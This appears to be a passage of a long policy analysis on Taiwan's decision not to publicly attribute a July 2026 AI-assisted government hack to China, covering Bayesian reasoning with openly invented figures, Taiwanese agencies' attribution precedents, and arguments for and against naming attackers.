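Chen (2026) describes this problem in *Countering AI with AI*, a December follow-up on UAT-10147 for Cisco Talos. Chen's team used AI models to help sort 6,360 files from the group, about 15 gigabytes of data. The models were good at summarising the files and reconstructing timelines. Conclusions about the group's intentions needed far more human checking, because the models were more likely to infer things that the evidence did not support. Human analysts can make the same mistake with an archive like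 Dream's, which contains a lot of detail about the attack but almost nothing about its purpose.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much each clue can contribute. All its numbers, including the starting ones, are invented, so it does not estimate who attacked Taiwan.

Suppose an analyst starts by giving a state agency a 35 per cent chance of being the operator, a contractor 25, an independent Chinese-speaking hacker 30 and an impostor 10. For each clue, the analyst estimates how likely it would be if each possibility were true, a figure called a likelihood. The analyst then multiplies each starting figure by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 100.

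The analyst starts with the simplified Chinese notes, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that each of the three Chinese-speaking operators would have left such notes. The figure for an impostor is 50 per cent, because an impostor could have posed as somebody else. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these figures gives 31.5 for the agency, 22.5 for the contractor, 27 for the independent hacker and 5 for the impostor. The total is 86, so the agency's probability is now 31.5 divided by 86, or about 37 per cent.

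The analyst estimates the probability of choosing targets like these at 0.6 for a state agency, 0.5 for a contractor or an impostor, and 0.15 for an independent hacker.

| | State agency | Contractor | Independent hacker | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 35% | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Likelihood of the notes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance after the notes | 37% | 26% | 31% | 6% |
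| Likelihood of the targets | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Chance after the targets | 51% | 31% | 11% | 7% |
| The same, with 0.4 for the independent hacker | 43% | 26% | 25% | 6% |

The Chinese notes barely change the probabilities. They make an impostor less likely and each of the other three possibilities about a percentage point more likely, but they don't help distinguish among those three. Even the effect on the impostor is debatable, because someone who wanted to frame another country for an attack on Taiwan would nearly always choose China. If the analyst therefore raises the likelihood of Chinese notes from an impostor to 0.9, the same as for the other three, the notes make no difference.

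The choice of targets accounts for nearly all of the result, and most of its effect comes from the 0.15 assigned to an independent hacker. That number reflects the view that such a hacker could choose targets anywhere in the world and would rarely pick a justice ministry, a nuclear regulator and a group of energy companies, especially without trying to make money from them. Raising it to 0.4 more than doubles the chance that the operator was an independent hacker, from 11 to 25 per cent.

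Some evidence suggests that 0.15 is too low. The Zhuhai hacker spent days targeting a Malaysian government body. UAT-10147, which is after money, tried to break into a Vietnamese government server. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, the security company Gambit found that a single "threat actor" had used commercial AI tools to get into nine government organisations in Mexico. Trend Micro counted six victims in what is probably the same campaign but calls the attackers a group, so more than one person may have been involved. The agents in the July attack may have picked some of the targets themselves.

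But these cases are mostly evidence that independent hackers attack governments, and less that they pick out one government to attack. UAT-10147's files listed more than 650,000 systems worldwide, and anyone who scans that many will come across some ministries. The July operator started with a single Taiwanese government portal and worked outwards. A figure between 0.15 and 0.4 seems reasonable, but nobody has the data to narrow it down.

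The analyst also has to avoid counting a clue twice. If the starting 35 per cent for a state agency already accounts for the victim being Taiwan's government, the likelihoods should cover only the other details of the targeting, and the targeting would then change the result less. The calculation also assumes that one of the four possibilities is true. It leaves out, for example, a Russian speaker who wasn't trying to frame anyone but whose Chinese-made model wrote its notes in Chinese.

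With these figures, the chance that the Chinese state sponsored the attack, through an agency or a contractor, is 82 per cent if the independent hacker's likelihood is 0.15 and 69 per cent if it is 0.4. The independent hacker becomes more probable than the state agency only if that likelihood exceeds 0.7, which would require the analyst to believe that a lone hacker was more likely than a spy agency to choose these targets.

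Tenable's ranking is much more sensitive to the value assumed for how independent hackers choose their victims. Its leading explanation roughly corresponds to the contractor and the independent hacker combined. At 0.15, those two together have 42 per cent, well behind the state agency's 51. At 0.4, they have 51 per cent and the state agency has 43, which matches Tenable's order, with state sponsorship close behind. The order changes at about 0.28, so a modest disagreement about the value can reverse it.

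## When Taiwan names China, and which agency does it

Taiwanese officials have repeatedly accused China of hacking, sometimes while publishing less evidence than Dream did about the July attack. How directly they blame China depends on which agency is speaking and whether it is describing a year of attacks or a single break-in.

### Investigators and police

The Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau made its accusation in August 2020. Liu Chia-zung, deputy director of its cyber security investigation office, told reporters that hackers had been breaking into government agencies and their computer contractors since 2018. Liu named four groups (Blacktech, Taidoor, MustangPanda and APT40) and said the government believed the Chinese Communist Party backed Blacktech and Taidoor, the Taipei Times reported.

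The hackers had covered their tracks, and apart from about 6,000 government emails leaked in one case, investigators could not tell what had been taken. They were still checking whether any Taiwanese companies or individuals had helped. The newspaper reported the bureau's claim that both groups were linked to the party but gave no technical reason for it.

Taiwan has therefore named a sponsor before while large questions were still open, and the bureau did so about two years after the earliest break-ins. Taiwan could still accuse a country over the July attack, though it hasn't done so in five months.

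Police named an individual suspect in 2025. On 6 February a hacker calling himself CrazyHunter attacked MacKay Memorial Hospital in Taipei with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The hospital refused to pay US$100,000, and on 28 February the hacker put the personal data of about 16.6 million patients up for sale. The Criminal Investigation Bureau, a police body separate from the Investigation Bureau, found similar code and methods in attacks on 11 organisations. It traced network addresses to Lo Chengyu, a 20-year-old employee of an internet security firm in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, and issued a wanted notice for him, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

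The police identified Lo as the operator, accused him of extortion, and put the proceeds at US$1 million or more. They did not suggest in these accounts that the Chinese state was involved. His job alone doesn't show that it was, although some Chinese security firms do hack for the government.

FTV News' *MacKay Memorial Hospital’s hacker identified as 20-year-old man from China* (2025) quotes Rufus Lin, head of the police's High-Tech Crime Center, as saying that Lo was the first Chinese hacker whose real identity the police had verified. The Taipei Times called Lo the first Chinese hacker whom Taiwanese authorities had identified, which seems too broad, because in 2023 the Investigation Bureau had already identified a Chinese suspect in the sale of data on 23 million people.

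The first account of the case was also incomplete. In April 2025 the police presented CrazyHunter as one man in Zhejiang. In August the Investigation Bureau described it as a group, and the authorities arrested two of its alleged Taiwanese clients and released them on bail (Dissent (2025), in *Taiwanese associated with Chinese group behind cyberattacks arrested*). If the ministry had named a culprit in August 2026, six weeks after the July attack, it would similarly have risked having to add to its account later.

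### The National Security Bureau

The National Security Bureau names China more freely than any other Taiwanese agency. Its January 2026 report, *Analysis on China's Cyber Threats to Taiwan's Critical Infrastructure in 2025*, blames China's "cyber army" for the millions of daily attempts discussed earlier.

The Taipei Times reported that 57 per cent of the hacking exploited flaws in hardware and software, 21 per cent flooded targets with traffic, 18 per cent tricked staff and 4 per cent went through suppliers. Attacks on hospitals and emergency services rose by 54 per cent, and those on the energy sector rose about tenfold. But Focus Taiwan's *China launched 2.63 million daily cyberattacks against Taiwan in 2025* (2026) pointed out that the Bureau did not say how many attempts succeeded.

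Press accounts of the report contain little evidence about who was behind any one attack. The Bureau cites the timing of the attacks and says that agencies in NATO, the European Union and the Indo-Pacific have repeatedly identified China as a main source of threats. It also says it exchanges information with more than 30 countries and investigates malicious relay computers jointly with partners abroad. That work could produce good evidence, but the Bureau does not appear to have published any.

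It is also unclear whether everyone in the total works for the Chinese state. The Bureau's list of Chinese hackers' activities includes at least 20 cases of ransomware at major hospitals and the sale of stolen medical data on criminal forums. CrazyHunter did both in 2025. The press accounts do not identify the 20 cases, but if the MacKay attack is among them, the Bureau has counted it as part of a Chinese campaign, while the police treated it as extortion.

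Two parts of the government can describe the same kind of attack differently. The Bureau said in a report to parliament that attacks on government networks rose by 17 per cent in 2025 to an average of 2.8 million a day, and attributed them to China, according to VOI's *Taiwan Reports Spike In Cyberattacks From China*. The digital minister gave the same daily figure in November 2026, reportedly without naming a country. The minister may have been repeating the Bureau's number or quoting a newer one that happened to match.

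### The foreign ministry

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs comments when hacking involves diplomacy. In two recent cases, it commented only after a foreign government had made the accusation.

In March 2024 hackers stole more than 20,000 documents from the government of Palau, a Pacific island country and one of the 12 states that recognise Taiwan. The documents reportedly included files on American radar sites and hundreds of papers about relations with Taiwan. Palau's leaders blamed China in the New York Times. "Everything points in that direction," said President Surangel Whipps Jr.

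When Taiwan's Central News Agency asked for a comment, the foreign ministry condemned "bad-intentioned people" and promised to help Palau against "authoritarian infiltration". It did not directly name China (Focus Taiwan, 2024). People in Taipei could easily have guessed that it meant China, but the ministry had not committed itself to a finding.

Taiwan's foreign ministry was more direct in March 2025, after American prosecutors charged ten people over a years-long hacking campaign. Eight worked for i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services, and two for China's Ministry of Public Security. The foreign ministry, one of the listed targets, confirmed that Chinese hackers had tried to break in but said its own investigation had found no successful attempt, according to the Taipei Times.

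Several things may explain the difference. In 2025 the foreign ministry was itself a target, and it could cite an indictment with named defendants, whereas Palau's president had offered an opinion in an interview. Confirming the American account also did the ministry little harm, because it could say at the same time that the hackers had failed.

### The digital ministry and NoName057

The Ministry of Digital Affairs has itself named attackers at least once. In September 2024, hackers hit Taiwanese websites with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with so many requests that real visitors cannot get through. A pro-Russian group, NoName057, said on Telegram that it was responding to remarks by President Lai Ching-te, who had argued that if China's claim to Taiwan were really about territory, Beijing would also want back the land it lost to Russia.

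The Administration for Cyber Security at first said only that Taiwan faced attacks "from overseas" because of its special political situation. It added that it was exchanging information with other countries and that this information had to stay confidential (Taipei Times, 2024). This is very close to what the ministry said in August 2026, even though a group had by then all but claimed responsibility for the attacks.

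The ministry changed course within days. It named NoName057 and a second group, RipperSec, after the floods briefly disrupted the stock exchange and a large bank's website, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Hit Taiwan Bourse, Bank in Surprise Attack* (2024). The ministry cited an analysis by the security company Radware and confirmed press reports that a Russian group had claimed responsibility, so it was repeating the attackers' own claim.

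Officials varied in how much of this they stated as their own view. At a press conference, then-minister Huang Yen-nun spoke of 45 attacks that groups had claimed (Taiwan News). The response team TWCERT/CC likewise wrote in its newsletter that NoName057 and RipperSec "claimed" (聲稱) to have attacked. *Pro-Russia Hackers Accused of Targeting Taiwan's Computer Systems* (Akinloye, 2024) reports that by late October the Administration's director-general, Tsui-Chuan Hsieh, was accusing both groups outright. Huang was more careful about traffic floods that hit several private companies that month, and linked only some of the hackers behind them to NoName057, Shan reported.

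None of these officials accused the Russian state of ordering the attacks. The Ministry of Digital Affairs came closest in a press release, where it blamed unnamed "international hacker groups" and, two paragraphs later, cited an American report on hacking by the Russian military.

The same week, an unnamed official described to reporters the defences the ministry had built since "China's 2022 DDoS offensive", which coincided with a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives (Taipei Times, 2024). So officials do sometimes blame China for a specific attack, at least anonymously and two years later.

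The ministry had less information to work with in August 2026. Press reports mention no claim of responsibility for the July attack, and the only outside analysis, by Dream, named no group.

### How the ministry's own reports describe attackers

The ministry publishes an annual report on the state of cybersecurity and a shorter one every month. These are better evidence of its habits than its answers to reporters, because it writes them on its own schedule.

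In its report on 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs mentions Chinese hackers only in the chapter on the rest of the world. It cites a finding by the American security company CrowdStrike that activity by groups linked to China rose by 150 per cent in a year. It also describes attacks on Ukraine by the Russian group Sandworm, citing another company, ESET.

The chapter on Taiwan's own government, by contrast, does not suggest the attackers' nationality. The ministry describes five waves of emails from advanced persistent threats and calls the senders "hackers" (駭客) throughout. In one wave, they took over genuine email accounts and sent messages about official business. In another, they pretended to be recruiting volunteers. In its conclusion, the ministry warns that "state-level" (國家級) threats are growing more severe as geopolitical risks rise, but does not name a state.

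The earlier annual report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *113年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2025), has a section on the 2024 DDoS attacks that does not mention NoName057 or RipperSec, although the ministry had publicly named both seven months before. The report comes close to identifying China only when it advises officials to be suspicious of email attachments whose file names contain garbled text or simplified Chinese characters.

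Both annual reports list countries only as the locations of relay machines, the last computers that an attack passed through. The United States came first in both years, with 28 per cent of foreign relays in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025, followed by the Netherlands. Germany came third in 2024 and Japan in 2025, each with 6 per cent, so China's share was at most 6 per cent in both years. About 40 per cent of all relay addresses were inside Taiwan.

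If the National Security Bureau simply went by the location of the last computer each attack passed through, and saw roughly the same traffic as the ministry, these numbers imply that it would blame the United States far more often than China. It is probably using other evidence, counting different attacks, or both.

The monthly reports follow the same pattern. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (December 2025)* (2025), a "China state-sponsored threat actor" appears in the digest of foreign news, in a summary of a warning by American and Canadian agencies about malicious software called BRICKSTORM. In the same issue, the people who had broken into a Taiwanese agency through its remote-access system are just "attackers". (The North Korean group in the April 2026 report was likewise named only in the foreign news.)

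The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (May 2026)* (2026) describes an attack that appears to be the work of someone who knew Taiwanese politics. Officials received emails about irregular declarations of political donations, with a threat to refer them to the Control Yuan, the body that investigates misconduct in government. A link in the emails led through a hacked website to a malicious file on Dropbox. Either a Chinese intelligence service or a Taiwanese criminal could have written the emails, and the ministry referred to the attackers only as "hackers".

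The August 2026 wording was therefore typical of the ministry. If anything, it was a little more specific than usual, since the ministry often gives no origin at all for attacks on its own agencies. Reporters who found it remarkable that the statement didn't name China were probably comparing it with the National Security Bureau's reports.

Taiwan's cybersecurity officials have not always avoided naming China. The ministry was created only in 2022 (Global Taiwan Institute, 2026). Before that, a Department of Cyber Security was responsible for government networks. Ahead of the January 2020 election, its director, Jyan Hong-wei, estimated that Chinese agencies were attempting about 30 million attacks a month. The ministry's reticence may be a newer custom, or Jyan may have felt free to name China because his estimate did not concern a particular attack.

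### How China answers

Chinese officials often don't answer Taiwan's accusations. The Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond to requests for comment on the Investigation Bureau's accusation in 2020 or on the National Security Bureau's report in January 2026, according to the Taipei Times and BusinessWorld's *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan infrastructure averaged 2.6 million a day in 2025*.

When Chinese officials do reply, they usually deny the accusation and criticize the evidence. After Palau's accusation, China's foreign ministry called it "extremely irresponsible" to jump to conclusions and make accusations "without valid evidence". That answer is convenient when the accusing government has published no evidence, but Beijing has also rejected detailed accusations.

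Beijing also says it punishes hackers. The CrazyHunter case could have tested this claim, because Taiwan's police had published the suspect's name and province. The police said little about whether they expected China to pursue him (Dissent (2025), in *Chinese hacker “Crazyhunter” behind ransomware attack on MacKay Hospital, others*).

China also makes detailed accusations against Taiwan. In September 2024 its Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, named three members of the Taiwanese military's Information, Communications and Electronic Force Command and accused them of hacking under the name "Anonymous 64". In March 2025 it named four more people who it said had hacked Chinese targets for the command. The command called the March accusation an "ungrounded fabrication" meant to intimidate the Taiwanese public, and accused China of cyberattacks, Sean Lin reported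 for Focus Taiwan. In June police in the Chinese city of Guangzhou offered rewards of 10,000 yuan (about US$1,400) each for some 20 people they described as hackers from the command.

Chinese police can't arrest anyone in Taipei, so the rewards are largely symbolic, but the people named may have to be careful about where they travel. Taiwan's agencies have not generally responded by naming Chinese officers. The National Security Bureau uses security companies' labels for groups, such as Flax Typhoon and APT41, and the Chinese hacker whom Taiwan's police pursued by name was a suspected extortionist, not an officer.

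### Totals and single incidents

Taiwan is much more willing to blame China for a year's cyberattacks as a whole than for a single attack. The table compares the August statement with the main precedents.

| Who spoke | About what | Whom they named |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation Bureau, 2020 | Break-ins at ten or more agencies over about two years | Four groups, two of them backed by the Chinese Communist Party |
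| Foreign ministry, 2024 | The attack on Palau | Nobody directly |
| Digital ministry, 2024 | A wave of DDoS attacks | Two groups that had claimed them |
| Foreign ministry, 2025 | Attempts on its own systems | Chinese hackers, after a US indictment |
| Police, 2025 | Ransomware attacks on 11 organisations | One Chinese suspect |
| National Security Bureau, 2026 | A year of attempts on critical infrastructure | China's "cyber army" and five groups |
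| Digital ministry, 2026 | The July attack | Nobody; the source was "overseas" |

No Taiwanese agency in these seven cases used its own evidence to blame the Chinese state for a single break-in within weeks. The 2020 announcement comes closest, but it followed a long investigation and covered several groups and many victims. The seven cases are not a complete record, and Taiwan may have made such an accusation at another time. Still, it would have been unusual for the ministry, or any other part of the government, to name China on 13 August.

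The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. The National Security Bureau can be wrong about thousands of individual attempts and still be right that China is the main source of attacks on Taiwan, but an agency that blames China for one break-in has to be right about that break-in. A victim, a rival company or Beijing can dispute the facts of one case, while hardly anyone outside the Bureau is in a position to dispute its figure of 2.63 million attempts a day.

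In its August editorial, the Taipei Times put the Bureau's count directly before its discussion of the July attack and reported the attempts as 2.6 million "cyberbreaches" a day. Even if every statement about the July attack in that passage is accurate, a reader could easily conclude that the government had blamed China for it.

Neither the National Security Bureau nor the Investigation Bureau appears to have said publicly who was behind the July attack. Their silence is more surprising because both agencies do name China in other cases. The National Security Bureau may still attribute the attack indirectly through its annual count, which covers government agencies as one of nine sectors. If it follows the same timetable as last time, its report on 2026 will come out in January 2027.

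## Why a government may decline to name the attacker

The ministry does not appear to have explained why it named no country. Its press release of 13 August, as 謝 reproduces it, gives no reason. The spokesperson cited confidentiality, as Wang and LaMattina also report, but that was before the ministry had admitted the attack. It was a reason for saying nothing at all, so it hardly explains why the ministry then described the hackers' tools and methods but left out their country. Liu writes that neither Taiwan nor Dream "would confirm the origin", which suggests that somebody asked, but quotes no answer.

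Every explanation below is therefore a hypothesis, and several could be true at once. Perhaps nobody made a deliberate decision. The ministry seldom gives the origin of attacks on its own agencies, and the official who drafted the press release may have followed habit.

### What a government weighs

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, then at King's College London, describes attribution as work at three levels rather than a technical problem that investigators either solve or don't. At the tactical level, investigators ask how the intruders got in. At the operational level, they ask what kind of attack it was and what sort of attacker could have organised it. At the strategic level, officials ask who was responsible, why, and what to do about it. Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it". Technical evidence alone rarely settles the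 strategic questions, and how much certainty a government demands depends on what is at stake.

The August statement was mostly tactical and left the strategic questions alone.

Rid and Buchanan accept that publishing evidence can expose an intelligence agency's sources and methods, but they think governments should usually release more than they are inclined to. Details make an accusation more believable, let outsiders find mistakes in it, and help other possible victims defend themselves.

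In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets argue that more public attribution is not always better. Before a government accuses anyone in public, it needs to understand the operation and the group behind it, and to consider the wider political situation, what its allies think and are doing, and the law. Egloff and Smeets recommend "strategic, coordinated pragmatism", which means keeping to one consistent goal while checking each case for possible damage.

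On this view, a government's silence reveals very little about what it knows. It may have excellent evidence but keep quiet because an accusation would achieve nothing. It may also accuse a country on mediocre evidence because its allies are about to do so.

The United Nations also has a loose standard for such accusations. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a report about how states should behave in cyberspace. They wrote that accusations that a state has organised or carried out wrongful acts "should be substantiated". They added that signs that an attack came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to hold that state responsible.

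The standard is not legally binding, and it does not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who must be allowed to see it. The American and British governments maintain that international law does not require them to publish their evidence. The standard also may not cover ordinary spying, because it concerns wrongful acts and international law does not clearly prohibit espionage.

Taiwan has no seat at the UN and took no part in writing the report, but it has a practical reason to follow it because Beijing usually replies to accusations by saying there is no evidence. The ministry said "overseas" and accused no state, so it had nothing to substantiate. If it had blamed the Chinese government based on the public clues alone, it would have struggled to meet even the report's loose standard. Accusing an individual, as Taiwan's police did in the MacKay hospital case, is different because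 it makes no claim about a state.

### The evidence may not have reached a sponsor

Investigators may have learned something about the operator without learning who, if anyone, gave the orders. The public evidence is limited to the operator, and researchers who recovered similar files in other cases learned no more than that. The ministry's vague reference to overseas "characteristics" is also consistent with this explanation.

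A more recent statement gives this a little support. On 3 December the National Institute of Cyber Security, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs supervises, said that since the middle of the year attackers had been using AI tools to scan and attack government agencies and companies indiscriminately (無差別). The Institute said AI has made weaknesses easier to find and exploit, widened the range of targets and left defenders less time for repairs, though the basic steps of an attack remain the same. If the Institute mostly sees attackers who will hit anyone, it has reason to be careful about assuming that a state is behind a new case. But it was describing half a year of incidents, and the July operator seems to have been more selective, beginning with a single government portal.

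The main difficulty is the ministry's claim that it had fully investigated the "source". On 10 November, the Austrian newspaper Der Standard published an interview with the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing. Newtalk's account of the interview uses the phrase "attack sources" (攻擊來源) to introduce a list of countries. If the ministry used the same phrase in that sense in August, it knew the country and withheld it. But the word was ambiguous in the August statement, so this is suggestive at best.

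Thin evidence of a state sponsor is a good reason not to blame Beijing, but it is a weaker reason to say nothing about the operator. The ministry could have said, as Dream did, that the operator wrote in Chinese, or it could have said that the operator was probably in a particular country. In either case, it could have added that it had found no evidence of a state's involvement.

The Institute's investigation report would settle the matter if it has a section on the attackers and gives a level of confidence. Even a heavily redacted copy might show whether it has that section.

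### Naming could reveal intelligence methods

Suppose, for illustration, that Taiwan's intelligence service identified the operator by reading messages on a server in Guangzhou. If the government then named the operator's employer, Chinese investigators would ask how Taiwan knew and might discover its access to the server. If they did, Taiwan could no longer monitor later operations run from that server.

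In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for a cyberattack on Sony Pictures but said it couldn't release all its evidence because it had to protect its sources and methods. Several outside experts were unconvinced. A month later, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had broken into North Korean networks years earlier, and that what they saw there had helped persuade President Obama that North Korea was responsible.

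The following year, hackers stole background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect", but the administration decided not to accuse it formally. According to the Washington Post, officials did not want to reveal what the United States could do in cyberspace, and they saw the theft as the sort of spying governments do to one another. Government personnel records were also stolen in the Taiwan attack, though on a far smaller scale.

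The decisive clue may also have come from a foreign government that would not let Taiwan use it in public.

But a government can name a country without publishing its evidence. The National Security Bureau blames China every January and discloses very little about how it knows. In August the ministry could also have pointed to the attackers' files without mentioning any source of its own, because Dream had announced that it possessed them and the operator already knew of the leak. A more specific accusation would have been harder to explain this way. If the ministry had named a Chinese army unit when nothing in Dream's account pointed to one, Beijing would have guessed that Taiwan had better evidence.

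One reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation is that only a classified assessment or later testimony from an intelligence official could confirm it, and either might stay secret for decades. A government can have secret reasons for any silence, so the lack of evidence for this explanation neither supports nor weakens it.

### Naming may be another agency's job

Most of Taiwan's record would fit a division of labour in which the ministry gets systems repaired, as the law requires, and the National Security Bureau accuses China.

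The government also had a forum for agreeing on who would speak. Minutes of the cabinet's cybersecurity council (國家資通安全會報, 2026) show that on 9 July the council told the ministry to make full use of its role as the council's staff and to coordinate between ministries in advance. The council normally meets every six months, but in an emergency the ministry can ask the council's convenor to approve a special task force and inform the other members afterwards. The decision on how the council will operate doesn't mention attribution, so it doesn't show that the ministry had to leave naming the attacker to somebody else.

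A strict rule against naming countries is unlikely, because the minister named several in an interview with Der Standard. The minister said that overseas attacks on Taiwan's government networks come mainly from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The minister also said that Chinese and Russian hackers coordinated attacks on Taiwan when Nancy Pelosi visited in 2022, and that a Taiwanese security company had recently helped to detect Chinese hackers inside two Finnish companies. The ministry evidently did not mind the publicity, since it supplied the photographs for Newtalk's article.

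So the head of the ministry can accuse Chinese hackers by nationality, over single incidents as well as yearly totals. The ministry may still have to wait for the intelligence services to make a finding before it can repeat it. The earlier accusations don't rule this out, because the Pelosi attacks were four years old and officials had already blamed China for them, and the Finnish victims were not the ministry's responsibility. The intelligence services have not made such a finding in public since August.

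A written procedure for clearing statements about cyberattacks would confirm such a rule, as would a draft of the August press release showing that the National Security Council or the Bureau had struck out a country's name.

### A criminal inquiry may have been open

Police have good reasons not to name a suspect early. The suspect might destroy evidence or avoid countries that would arrest them, and a premature accusation could complicate a trial. Breaking into a computer is a crime in Taiwan, and the theft of justice ministry records would be an obvious case for the Investigation Bureau. An investigation can delay an announcement and still lead to one, as in the MacKay hospital case, where police named their suspect about two months after the attack.

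Almost nothing else supports this explanation. The August statement does not mention police, prosecutors or the Investigation Bureau, and it describes the investigation into the source as complete. Inquiries in Taiwan are also not always kept secret. 謝 reported that the chipmaker TSMC said publicly in November that it was working with the investigating authorities, after somebody offered data on about 46,000 of its employees for sale. The ministry could have said in August that prosecutors had the case and it could not comment further, which would have been a simple and respectable answer. It apparently didn't, so an inquiry looks less likely to be the reason.

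This explanation is the easiest to confirm, at least if an inquiry succeeds. Prosecutors would eventually publish an indictment or the police would issue a wanted notice, and either would probably give the date the inquiry began. An unsuccessful inquiry might never become public.

### Naming may cost more than it achieves

China has published the names of Taiwanese officers it accuses of hacking and offered rewards for some of them, and it could do so again if Taiwan blamed it for this attack. If Taiwan's accusation turned out to be wrong, Beijing would bring up the mistake whenever Taiwan accused it again.

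Diplomacy gave the government another reason for caution, at least in July. The 18 August minutes of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs record that Deputy Minister Hou Yi-hsiu led a delegation to Chengdu, in western China, from 23 to 25 July. The delegation attended a meeting of digital and AI ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), one of the few international bodies in which Taiwan takes part. The Institute had sent its first warnings about the attack only three days before the meeting opened. Publicly accusing China that week would have put Hou in a very awkward position, because China was hosting him.

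The delegation was home by 13 August, so the Chengdu meeting can explain the silence in July much better than it can explain the wording in August. Nothing in the minutes connects the trip with the attack.

Fear of general political repercussions is also a doubtful explanation. Taiwan accuses China of hacking so often that one more accusation would not have changed relations much. In the Austrian interview, the minister also warned European industry that Chinese partners might absorb its core technology and then force it out of the market, which suggests that avoiding offense to Beijing was not an overriding concern. A specific accusation would still be easier for Beijing to dispute than a general one.

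Naming the attacker might also bring little benefit. Taiwan can't arrest a hacker in mainland China, and sanctions from Taipei would have little effect on a Chinese intelligence service. The National Security Bureau's annual accusations have not visibly reduced the number of attacks it counts, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the accusations.

The best proof that the ministry was worried about political consequences would be a memo to the cabinet weighing them. Without one, the ministry's response to another attack could serve as a test. Suppose a security company publishes equally strong evidence against a Russian or North Korean operator, and nobody has claimed responsibility. If the ministry names the country within days, it would seem to be making an exception for China. If it says "overseas" again, political consequences become a much less convincing explanation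 for what it did in August.

The simplest explanation for the wording, on present evidence, is that no sponsor had been identified and the ministry followed its usual practice. Political caution may also have contributed.

### The case for naming

People whose records the hackers copied have the most direct interest in knowing who did it. A justice ministry employee might watch for fake bank messages if the thief was a fraudster, but should think twice about flattering job offers from strangers, possibly for years, if it was a foreign intelligence service. The ministry can tell people that their data has leaked without naming the attacker, but it can't give them good advice about what to expect.

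Naming the attacker would also help other governments connect cases, though they don't need a name to close exposed systems. The alert that STUST reposted at the end of August gave Taiwan's agencies clear instructions without naming a culprit. But if Taiwan identified the July operator, Thai investigators could check whether the same person had broken into their finance ministry. Taiwan could tell them privately, and perhaps it has, but that wouldn't help the countries and companies it didn't tell.

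Whether naming an attacker also deters hackers is disputed. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing commercial secrets, and in September 2015 President Xi Jinping promised that China would not conduct or support such theft. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, found that successful break-ins by China-based groups had been falling since about mid-2014. American pressure may have helped, but the report also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. The United States could also threaten sanctions that Taiwan cannot.

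Naming an attacker also creates a record. Allies, courts and historians can use a dated finding about one attack, with a stated level of confidence, and later investigators can correct it. An annual total can't be used this way, because nobody can tell whether it includes a particular attack. Taiwan has another reason to want such records, because it is shut out of the UN's discussions on cyberspace and well-documented cases are one of the few ways it can influence what other countries regard as normal behaviour.

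Taiwan could accept these arguments without accusing the Chinese state. The ministry could have written that the operator probably had a connection with China, that its confidence in this was low or moderate, and that it had reached no conclusion about a sponsor. That would have been more informative than "overseas" without claiming more than the evidence supported.

The main argument against naming a country is the harm a wrong accusation would do. If somebody had planted the simplified Chinese text, an official accusation would be what that person wanted. A false accusation would also make people less likely to believe true ones. It was reasonable to take time over this in August. When Microsoft said in March 2021 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had been breaking into its Exchange email servers, the American and British governments did not make the same accusation until July. By December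 2026 Taiwan's government had had about as long, and avoiding a rushed judgment had become a less persuasive reason for not naming a country.

### Reactions in Taiwan

Taiwanese critics seem to have paid very little attention to the ministry's decision not to name a country. The Taipei Times devoted its editorial of 21 August to the attack, which it described as "believed to be linked to China". It called for better laws, backup systems and closer monitoring, and for a mechanism for like-minded countries to share intelligence about AI attacks in real time. The editorial did not discuss the ministry's decision, either to criticise it or to defend it.

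Legislators had a chance to raise it on 18 November, when the minister appeared before the Transportation Committee. According to 報新聞's *個資外洩頻傳 林宜敬：72小時內修補、通報、通知客戶* (2026), recent data leaks dominated the questions. Hsu Chih-chieh raised the loss of 690,000 records from a travel platform and about 100,000 from the Bureau of Consular Affairs, and asked what the government was doing. Wan Mei-ling and Hung Meng-kai asked how hackers had got into the Bureau and what checks it had made beforehand. The minister answered by listing measures for companies, which must install urgent fixes within 72 hours and also have 72 hours to report a leak to the authorities and tell their customers.

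The article mentions no question about the July attack or about who was behind any of the leaks. This was mainly a budget meeting, held three months after the statement, and legislators may have pressed the ministry earlier or in writing. Still, they asked why defences had failed. That subject is better for embarrassing a government than the attacker's nationality, because a minister can be blamed for a badly protected website but not for the existence of Chinese hackers.

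Many Taiwanese may also have already assumed that China was responsible. If so, an official who declines to name it doesn't seem to be hiding much.

### A suspicion that nobody has to defend

Readers who combine what Dream, the Financial Times and the ministry published will conclude that China attacked Taiwan. But none of the three has said that the Chinese government did it, so none would have to prove it.

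The Next Web observed that such stories now usually surface in this order, with a private company finding the attack and a government confirming it afterwards. It added that it was "not hard to read a subtext into the timing", but conceded that the public evidence does not make one explicit. In the Exchange case, governments eventually adopted the company's accusation and took responsibility for it. Taiwan's government has neither adopted nor rejected the suspicion.

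Not naming a country spares the ministry from having to release evidence, answer Beijing or admit a mistake later. It still gets most of the effect of an accusation, because the public suspects China. The ministry may have planned this if the newspaper's anonymous source was a Taiwanese official, but no public evidence shows that. It could equally have been surprised by the article and said as little as possible.

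Press reports can strengthen suspicion of China without adding evidence. Blanchard and Satter, for example, note that the ministry did not mention China, but they also describe Beijing's military drills and disinformation. This is relevant background, but it is not evidence about the July attack.

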